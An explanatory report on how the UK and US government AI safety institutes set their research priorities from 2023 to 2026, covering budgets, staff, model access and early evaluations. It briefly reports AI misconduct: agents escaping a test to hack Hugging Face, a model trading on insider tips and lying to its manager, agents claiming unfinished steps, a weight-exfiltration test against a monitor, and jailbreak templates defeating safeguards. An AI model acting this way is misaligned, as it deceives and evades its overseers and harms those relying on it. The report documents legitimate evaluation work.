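# How the UK and US government AI safety institutes chose and changed their research, 2023 to 2026

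## What these institutes are and what decides their research

In November 2023 the British and American governments each set up a small technical body to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Staff at both test the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before public release, and both bodies do some research on making such models safer. Neither regulates the industry. Both have far less money than the companies whose models they test, so someone has to choose which risks they study first.

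### The British and American bodies

The British body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names are abbreviated as UK AISI. It succeeded a short-lived Frontier AI Taskforce and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, it was to test new kinds of AI so that officials would know what each model can do, and to carry out fundamental research on keeping people safe as the technology changes. In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff. That July a new government under Andy Burnham decided to break up DSIT, and under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) responsibility for the institute "will move" to the Cabinet Office, the department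 that supports the prime minister. At the end of November the institute's website still named DSIT as its parent in the footer of the page for a letter from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), so either the transfer was incomplete or the footer was out of date.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan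 from a federal technology fund. UK AISI is much larger, with almost six times the money and more than three times the staff by Transformer's estimate. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. The loan probably accounts for most of the difference between the two ratios.

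Neither body can order a company to hand over a model, postpone a launch or repair a fault. Pre-deployment testing, the examination of a model before its public release, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. As Transformer points out, no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to take account of the American centre's findings, and no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress in mid-2026, would set them out. UK AISI has no direct regulatory power either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the minister for AI in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

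### Four kinds of work

Most of the two institutes' work is evaluation, alignment research, societal-impact research or security research. If a company were about to release a model that writes software, carries out long tasks without supervision and holds spoken conversations, researchers in each field would want to know something different about it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a new model access to a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests, which rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a human expert. Automated tests are quick, but they often miss the upper limit of a model's ability. UK AISI therefore also uses what it calls expert probing,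 in which cyber and AI specialists work on a model together to find the least human input it needs to finish a task.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers would study whether the new model, which can break into a network, would ever do so unasked, and what training would prevent it. Control is a related area of research on ways to restrict and oversee a system that may already be somewhat misaligned. UK AISI lists alignment and control as separate areas, so any count of its alignment work depends on whether control is included.

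Societal-impact research is about how AI affects people and institutions in ordinary use, even without an attacker or a malfunction. A researcher would ask whether lonely people come to rely on the new model's voice, whether its answers change people's opinions, and what happens to hospitals or banks that depend on it when it fails. UK AISI splits this work between a human influence team and a societal resilience team.

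Security research covers AI-enabled cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, as well as defences against them. Researchers ask who would misuse a new model, what it would let them do that an internet search would not, and how to stop them. For its work on crime, UK AISI and other government bodies wrote a set of requests for illegal help, such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors. Researchers reworded and repeated the requests to make a large dataset, ran it on various models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the test uses only text, allows a single exchange, and measures whether a model complies rather than whether a criminal would gain anything.

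These fields overlap considerably. A cyber evaluation is both testing and security work, and UK AISI's cyber team also studies defences, for example by compiling harmful and harmless prompts that developers can use to decide what a model should refuse. Another of its tests checks whether a model can secretly copy an AI system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate task as a second model watches for misconduct. This evaluation concerns security because it involves theft, and it concerns alignment researchers because the model has to conceal what it is doing. The overlap also shows in UK AISI's list of research areas, which puts the manipulation of humans under autonomy but gives influence on people's views a separate heading.

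In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the American centre, CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. These are purposes, whereas the British list consists of research questions. The same test of a model could serve several of these purposes, so a government can announce a turn towards security while a team keeps running last year's tests under a new heading. A government can also keep a heading after the work under it has stopped.

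### Five means of setting a portfolio

A research portfolio is the set of areas an organisation works on and the share of money, staff and attention each receives. The organisation's remit, budget, staff, access to models and permission to publish determine its portfolio. Different parties control these five factors, and any of them can alter the research without anyone announcing a change.

An institute's remit is the purpose that ministers, a president or a law give it, including what it should not work on. In a statement to the UK Parliament in February 2025, the British government said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". A team leader who hears that can stop proposing studies of bias without anyone recording a decision to end them.

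Budgets affect research partly through their size. If the total stays flat while each new model costs more to test, testing takes money from everything else. Governments also fund the institutes for particular purposes. In budget slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) set out a plan to raise CAISI's funds from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year, with the stated aims of faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government presented an extra £120 million for UK AISI as part of a package against cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

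An institute's research also depends on its staff's expertise. If a specialist in emotional reliance on chatbots leaves and the director gives the post to a malware analyst, the research changes even if the published agenda stays the same. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that when DSIT came to an end, Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Directors matter more than most staff because they do the hiring. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up UK AISI, became its director in August 2026 as the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. In the United States, the White House removed a new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026.

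Companies largely control access to their models. If a developer gives testers three days with a model instead of three weeks, they have time for automated tests but little for expert probing. The kind of access also matters. A cyber tester can learn much by sending a model tasks and reading its responses, but someone studying how criminals or lonely people actually use a chatbot needs records of real conversations, which only the developer holds. UK AISI's plans to analyse usage data therefore depend on partnership with developers.

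The last of the five is permission to publish. Researchers who cannot publish on a subject tend to move to other subjects or employers, and outsiders then have no way to notice the change. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By contrast, British Prime Minister Burnham's office published a letter that November which the AI Security Institute (2026) had addressed to him a day earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems. But publishing the letter served Burnham's purposes, since he was about to argue for an international agreement on AI. UK AISI still withholds the full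 scope of its methods and objectives as too sensitive, and its research agenda names dual-use science, the area concerned with misuse of scientific ability, without giving details.

### Governments and names

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute founded; Rishi Sunak (Conservative) is prime minister | US AI Safety Institute founded; Joe Biden (Democrat) is president |
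| July 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour) becomes prime minister | |
| January 2025 | | Donald Trump (Republican) becomes president again |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| 3 June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) becomes prime minister | |
| By 12 October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

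AFP's *Burnham becomes new UK PM after meeting king* (2026) gives the day of Burnham's appointment. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote in a letter to Onwurah that he had announced the British renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February (Kyle, 2025). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates the first American renaming to 3 June 2025. The second American renaming is harder to date, but the newest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a few weeks after Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

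Only one of the three renamings came within six months of a change of government in the same country. Kyle renamed the British institute seven months after Starmer took office, and the American centre took its present name more than a year and a half into Trump's second term.

### What the evidence can show

Spending by research area would be the most direct measure of an institute's portfolio, but UK AISI gives its budget as a single total, and NIST's slides give CAISI's as a single line. Departmental accounts may break the spending down further. Without such a breakdown, the substitutes are team lists, job advertisements, publications and grants, each of which gives a distorted picture.

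A team list counts staff but leaves out computing, which can be a large cost in testing. UK AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its £66 million. Job advertisements show what managers hoped to build, but not which teams closed. Publications come out months after the decisions behind them and leave out secret work, so counting papers overstates alignment and societal research relative to chemical and biological research. This method hardly works at all for the American centre after June 2026. Grants show only what outsiders receive. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI supports, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, but that money comes from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders, and the amount does not show how many of the institute's own staff work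 on alignment.

The two countries' records also differ in quality. For Britain there are ministers' letters, a detailed research agenda and correspondence with a parliamentary committee. Accounts of the American centre in 2026 rely on unnamed sources. The CNA report, for example, repeats a story from The Information, a technology news site, which attributed it to a White House official and a senior Commerce official. Transformer's account of the centre's current role relies on two unnamed sources and appears in an article that argues for a stronger centre.

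Official reasons for a change need the same care. The British statement of February 2025 presented the new name as a better fit for "the priorities they have always focussed on", but a minister defending a change has an incentive to call it continuity. Comparing what the teams did before and after is a safer test. Because both bodies examine many of the same models, a change forced by the technology should appear in similar form in both countries at about the same time. A change in only one country, soon after a new minister or a new budget, suggests that politics or money caused it. This comparison is rough, because a centre with $15 million may see the same danger as an institute with £66 million but be unable to pay for the work.

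## The first British programme: testing comes first, 2023 to 2024

The British institute began as a team meant partly to build AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies adapt for many products. Carter writes in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* that the money was meant to build sovereign capabilities in such models as well as to help guide AI safety. Seven months later the team had become a safety institute with no model of its own, and its first job was to test companies' models.

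### From Taskforce to institute

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June and reported to Sunak and to Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the new body on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and gave it similar freedom to act. On 7 September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems.

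Building models stopped being part of the programme during these months. Tech Monitor reported that when the Taskforce was new, Sunak would not commit it to building a state-owned language model, which the press had nicknamed BritGPT. In November the UK government moved only the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations into the institute. The Taskforce's two other missions, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in DSIT. At a hearing later published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a Lords committee asked about a sovereign model. The government's witness acknowledged that officials had talked mostly about safety because so much effort had gone into the institute and the summit. The witness wished they had given innovation equal emphasis.

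Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The government launched it on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Hogarth remained chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The institute also kept the Taskforce's advisory board, which included the director of GCHQ.

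### The original scope

In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute three functions: developing and running evaluations, doing basic safety research (partly with outside researchers), and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government also said the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release models and would not certify any system as safe.

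The institute initially planned to cover a very wide range of harms. In the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised work on "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the gravest and least likely danger, humanity losing control of AI altogether. The founding paper listed four areas for early evaluations. The range had narrowed by the time the institute restated its priorities in February 2024 and published its first technical results that May.

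| Area | Founding paper, November 2023 | Priorities, February 2024 | Technical results, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, acquiring weapons | Chemistry and biology, cyber attack | Chemistry and biology, cyber attack |
| Society | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, democracy and trust, discrimination | Direct effects on people who use AI, and what they use it for | None |
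| Safeguards | Ways to break safeguards, insecure model weights | Strength of safeguards against attack | Resistance to simple attacks |
| Loss of control | Deceiving overseers, self-replication, resisting intervention, building stronger AI | Self-replication, persuading or deceiving people, building stronger AI | Software and other digital tasks without supervision |

AISI first narrowed its work on misuse by dropping disinformation campaigns. These were on the November list, but in February its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) limited misuse to chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, which it said could do significant large-scale harm. The institute explained that it had started with risks that were significant and plausible and that it or a partner had the expertise to assess. Even a serious harm could therefore drop down the list if neither the institute nor a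 partner knew how to measure it.

### Why testing came first

The companies' promises at Bletchley concerned testing. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, says the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. It does not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. The government's summary of the whole summit was firmer, stating that countries and developers had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted at the time that nobody had made clear which models the tests would cover, or when.

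Although the agreement was loose, it gave the institute access to the companies for testing that it did not have for other kinds of research. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were committed to "deep model access", so that government researchers could work on evaluations without constraint. By November the government said it would seek the same priority access for the institute. The institute had no model of its own to study, so it depended on these offers, which the companies had made for testing.

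Testing also had a deadline. The government's first milestone for the institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the models that companies expected to release in 2024. Safety research had no comparable deadline, so it could wait. The founding paper limited it to questions that universities and companies could not or would not take up. This could have included ways to analyse training data for bias, methods for safer open-source release and better ways of measuring AI's gradual effects on society.

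Ministers could have models tested without passing a new law. Sunak's government thought early or broad regulation would damage innovation, but it wanted to show that companies were under some scrutiny. Sunak, quoted by Rappler, argued that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that governments should not rely on them "to mark their own homework". Officials also argued that some tests require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, and that only a government can run those. Testing also appealed to people who disagreed about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, advised the Taskforce, while Yann LeCun of Meta, a prominent sceptic, welcomed the institute as a source of hard data in a field he considered full of speculation.

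A lack of money probably did not determine the order of the work. The government said the £100 million was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Ministers also promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 allocation every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money, though the founding paper did not state the yearly amount. Staff had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers.

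Researchers were much scarcer than money. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the hardest task for Hogarth's team was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because industry pay had risen sharply and the best-known companies offered prestige and a chance to learn. In June 2023 DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to work there. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' total years of experience with frontier AI. The total passed 50 in September and stood at 150 at the end of October, when Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team's capacity had tripled. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 168 years of experience, 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. By May there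 were more than 30.

The Taskforce advertised in particular for researchers interested in assessing the risks of frontier models, which reinforced its choice of testing. Partner organisations filled gaps in the team. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, worked on cyber attacks, and ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, worked on whether models could act and copy themselves without help. Hogarth's team had 11 partners in October and more than 20 by February. With their help, a team of two dozen could assemble a set of tests much faster than it could build a research programme.

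The institute's research on societal impacts depended heavily on individual appointments. In October 2023 Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director, but by February 2024 they had agreed to collaborate in other ways. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, took charge of societal impacts, and the institute began to emphasise AI's effects on people's psychology and beliefs. When UK AISI described its priorities again in October 2024, its examples of societal impact were the manipulation of beliefs and the safety of AI advice. The description did not include bias, and four months later Peter Kyle told Parliament that deciding what counts as bias was not central to the institute's work.

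### The first findings

The institute had studied bias at the start. In February 2024 it published summaries of work it had shown at Bletchley, including an experiment in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. Researchers varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations and kept the rest of the profile the same. When the parents were affluent, the model advised a teenager who liked French and history to become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent. Unlike many earlier tests of bias, the experiment tied bias to a measurable difference in later earnings.

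The other demonstrations concerned misuse and autonomy. UK AISI gave language models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023. With Trail of Bits, it broke a cyber attack into separate tasks and asked experts to judge how well a model did each one. They concluded that the model might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, although nobody compared the results with what novices could do unaided. Apollo Research, a non-profit, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then had a colleague pass it a tip. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often lied about it to its manager. The institute said that these were demonstrations for policymakers and not robust research.

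UK AISI published its first proper results on 20 May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul. In April it had tested five publicly available language models in four domains. It identified the models only by colour.

The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must solve a security problem to find a hidden string of text. Researchers used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 they had commissioned privately. A model had three attempts at each, with tools for running code and editing files. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set but made little progress on the university set. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which suggests they had not simply memorised answers from their training data.

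For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote more than 600 private questions and compared the models' answers with those of specialists, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. Most of the models performed about as well as the specialists. This was the most alarming of the four findings, but the evidence had limitations. Only two experts answered each question in basic biology. A second model marked the answers, and although it almost never passed an answer that a human had marked wrong, it often disagreed with humans about partly correct answers. Its agreement score with humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human markers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A more important limitation was that the questions tested only knowledge. The institute had started randomised trials to find out whether a person with access to the model would succeed in a laboratory.

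The tests of autonomy used software and other digital tasks, which researchers sorted by how long a human expert would need. Two models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that would take an expert under an hour. No model finished any of the long tasks, some of which would take an expert up to 20 hours. The models often planned well but failed to check their work, and sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished.

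In the safeguards test, researchers asked four models harmful questions, first directly and then with simple tricks, such as placing the question inside a template. Without the tricks, most models refused most of the time, although one complied with 28 per cent of the institute's private questions. With them, all four models answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. The researchers also checked whether the tricks made the models' answers worse, since a useless answer does less harm. They tried the tricks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial loss of accuracy.

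These results are long out of date as measurements of AI. In September 2026 UK AISI was publishing tests of how often a model attacked software suppliers without permission in simulation. But the 2024 results still show that the first programme was good at comparing several models on the same tasks, finding weak safeguards and warning ministers about a trend. It had not yet shown that it could quickly examine a secret model before a launch.

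### Inspect

The institute ran the May tests on its own software, Inspect, which it released for free on 21 April 2024, by its own account. Inspect handles the parts of an evaluation that do not depend on the subject. A tester supplies the questions or tasks, and Inspect puts them to a model, gives the model tools if the task needs them, manages conversations over several turns, and can pass the answers to a second model for marking. The same software can therefore run a chemistry quiz or a simulated break-in, and another laboratory can repeat a test without rebuilding the software.

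Releasing the software was a decision about research priorities, because engineers who write and maintain a general tool have less time for the institute's own tests. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth presented the software as a way to coordinate universities, start-ups, large companies and governments. The release was a sensible bet for an institute with 30 researchers, because if outsiders wrote tests in a common format, the institute could use them without employing an expert on every risk.

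The institute kept most of its own test questions and methods secret, however, because developers who saw them could train their models to pass. Outsiders could build tests with Inspect but could not check the government's. Releasing Inspect also committed the institute more deeply to evaluation. The software suits tasks that a computer can present and mark, and is much less useful for studying how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely person.

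### The dispute over assurance

Three days before the May results, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the whole approach was failing to show whether AI systems were safe. It made several separate arguments, which would need different answers.

A developer can train a model on the test questions, or choose evaluations on which it does well. A small change after the test can also undo a model's safeguards, so officials may learn little from testing about the version the public receives. A model's safety also depends on where people use it. A result for GPT-4 is weak evidence about the safety of a medical or educational product built on it, because the harm may come from how patients or pupils respond to the product.

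Other arguments concern the AI Safety Institute's lack of legal power. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared it to a drugs regulator that lets manufacturers set the standards and cannot refuse approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators legal rights to see models and training data and to block dangerous products. It expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps with a levy on industry to help pay for it.

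Events that spring supported the complaint about access. The AI Safety Newsletter summarised a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Hogarth gave a more positive account. He had announced in February that pre-deployment testing was under way, and in May he wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release and had seen real engagement from leading companies. Both accounts could be true if the institute had tested one model from one company. But Bletchley had raised expectations of more regular testing, and the institute's first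 detailed results covered only models that were already public.

The institute conceded much of the argument about assurance. In February it had called its work a "secondary check" and an extra layer of oversight, and had warned that its evaluations were preliminary and not comprehensive. In May it repeated that its results gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. It claimed only that tests could give governments early warning and developers findings to act on, and it had sent each developer the detailed results for its own model. Hogarth also accepted that many risks come from how people deploy a model, and announced a programme to make society more resilient, which became the institute's systemic safety grants.

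This defence describes the institute's own statements fairly, but ministers' statements less so. The launch press release offered the public "peace of mind", and the summit summary described state-led testing as though companies had firmly agreed to it. People who heard those promises could reasonably have expected an official check on each major model, but the institute had neither the powers nor the staff to do this.

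The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), published in July after interviews with 16 experts, narrowed the disagreement. The experts thought current tests were useful but insufficient, and reported that poor results did not always change a company's plans. The report ranked exploratory work to help set priorities and policy as the most workable government use of evaluations at the time, followed by investigations by regulators, with compulsory testing before release last. UK AISI was already doing exploratory work. New legal powers would have secured access and helped to stop companies from swapping one version for another, but the tests of 2024 were too crude to be the only basis for deciding whether a model should go on sale.

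## The American institute under Biden: a wide remit on ten million dollars

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. Two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to carry out its share. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the department promised standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, as well as test environments for researchers. British ministers had opened with a promise to test companies' models, while the Americans put more weight on standards, as one would expect of an institute inside NIST.

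### An order to a standards agency

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI through NIST's director. NIST had to extend two of its existing guides to cover generative AI, start work on benchmarks for auditing what models can do, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. National security was part of the work from the start, because the order emphasised "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such threats were helping non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception.

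Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report to the government. Until Commerce set its own conditions, this duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations). Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies would have had to report how their models performed in tests based on it, even though the guidance itself was voluntary.

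NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and has set standards for weights and measures and studied bias in facial recognition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Its scientists can work out how to measure something, publish the method and persuade companies to agree on it, but they cannot require anyone to use it.

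Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, thought cooperation would be enough because an accident would hurt the whole industry. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, she was asked why companies that already had this incentive needed a government institute. She replied that laboratories were producing different standards and that the government had knowledge of weapons and cyber attack that the laboratories lacked. This is a good case for having the institute, but a weaker one for relying on cooperation alone, because a company may decide that delaying a launch would hurt it more than ignoring a guideline.

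### The strategic vision

Kelly took charge in February 2024. She had come from the White House. In a Department of Commerce statement, Lael Brainard, her former superior there, called her "a key contributor" to the executive order. On 21 May the institute published its strategic vision. Its two principles, as NIST summarised them, were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

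That July, Kelly told CSIS that the institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, give developers and outside researchers clear guidelines, and coordinate work across companies, agencies and countries. It would build tests for a range of risks, to be used before a model's release. It would write guidance on testing models, reducing risks and handling synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video or text that AI has made or altered. It would also research why models produce the outputs they do and which safeguards work best.

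Kelly acknowledged that government bodies rarely combine testing, guidance and research. She argued that too little was known about AI to write permanent guidance, so the institute had to keep revising it as research and tests produced results. The research was meant to support the testing and guidance, which made it narrower than the word "fundamental" might suggest.

The remit ranged from faked images to biological weapons, but Kelly said the institute focused on the most advanced general models, and that existing regulators could deal with older forms of machine learning in lending or hiring. Much of the discrimination people already experienced from automated decisions therefore fell outside its main work.

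### The money and the staff

In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million for the institute. NIST's whole budget was just over $1.6 billion, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, so the institute could expect well under 1 per cent of it. Public Knowledge (2025) wrote in a coalition letter to Congress that under the law NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" for the institute, which set a maximum but guaranteed no funding. In *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the Center for AI Policy read the $10 million as covering two fiscal years, which would halve the annual figure.

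NIST had little to add from its own funds. Its overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent in the year the institute received its allocation, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reported that the director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress the agency had frozen hiring and cut back some programmes. Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, praised the work on AI but feared that new duties would draw attention away from NIST's core programmes. NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing.

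In a comparison of safety institutes, the Centre for Future Generations listed £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one. This exaggerates the gap, because the British sum covered more than one year. But the American institute had a broader list of duties than the British one and clearly less money to carry them out.

The institute did attract some well-known people. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* introduced five senior staff, who joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. One of the five, the new head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Kelly was still recruiting researchers in July. With so few people and so little money, the institute depended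 on work that others had already done or would do for free.

### Guidance first

The executive order set deadlines for documents, so the institute's first big publication was draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It was released on 26 July 2024, at the end of the order's 270-day deadline. The draft gave developers seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for preventing deliberate misuse, and outsiders had 45 days to comment. NIST also issued final guides on secure software, generative AI and American participation in international standards. Kelly told CSIS that agencies had not missed any deadlines under the order.

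Kelly counted fabricated depictions of events as misuse, along with cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The British institute had dropped disinformation campaigns from its misuse tests five months earlier. The American list may have stayed broader partly because guidance can cover a harm before anyone has a good test for it.

Another project dealt with synthetic content. Commerce sent the White House a final report on techniques for labelling such content and showing its origin, and NIST launched a challenge to find ways to detect it, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In October the institute asked for outside views on AI models built for chemistry and biology.

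### A consortium of 280 members

The institute could get outside expertise cheaply through a consortium, as NIST had often done before. Organisations had 75 days from 2 November 2023 to apply, and NIST received more than 600 letters of interest. On 8 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, and membership rose to about 280 by the summer. Members included AI developers, universities, charities, and health care and financial firms. They signed research agreements with NIST and were to help write guidelines on red-teaming, capability tests, risk management and the watermarking of synthetic content. By July, Kelly had set up groups within the consortium on biosecurity, safeguards and the use of NIST's risk management framework.

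NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Two years later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had never been clear what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may still have contributed advice to the published guidance, but without records, outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation came from NIST's scientists, a charity or a company that sells AI models. This matters more for this institute than for most, because its influence depended on companies and the public trusting its standards.

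### Access to models and the first joint test

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each agreement, the institute could receive the company's major new models before and after their public release, and the two would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute planned to work with UK AISI to give the companies feedback. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

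In their first joint test, the two institutes evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both had access for a limited period, and each ran its own tests. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read through the results for problems that might hide its real ability, such as a badly designed tool. They fixed these problems and then ran the full set of tasks. They also ran the same tasks on three models already public: the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

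Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. A program gave the model a task and a set of software tools, then repeatedly ran the command the model proposed and returned the result, until the model finished or reached the step limit. In the cyber tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This rule is reasonable because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again.

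| Area | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five sets; clearly below human experts on three sets | Results withheld |
| Cyber attack | 40 public challenges; 32.5% solved (best comparison model 35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private; 36% solved at "apprentice" level (best comparison model 29%) |
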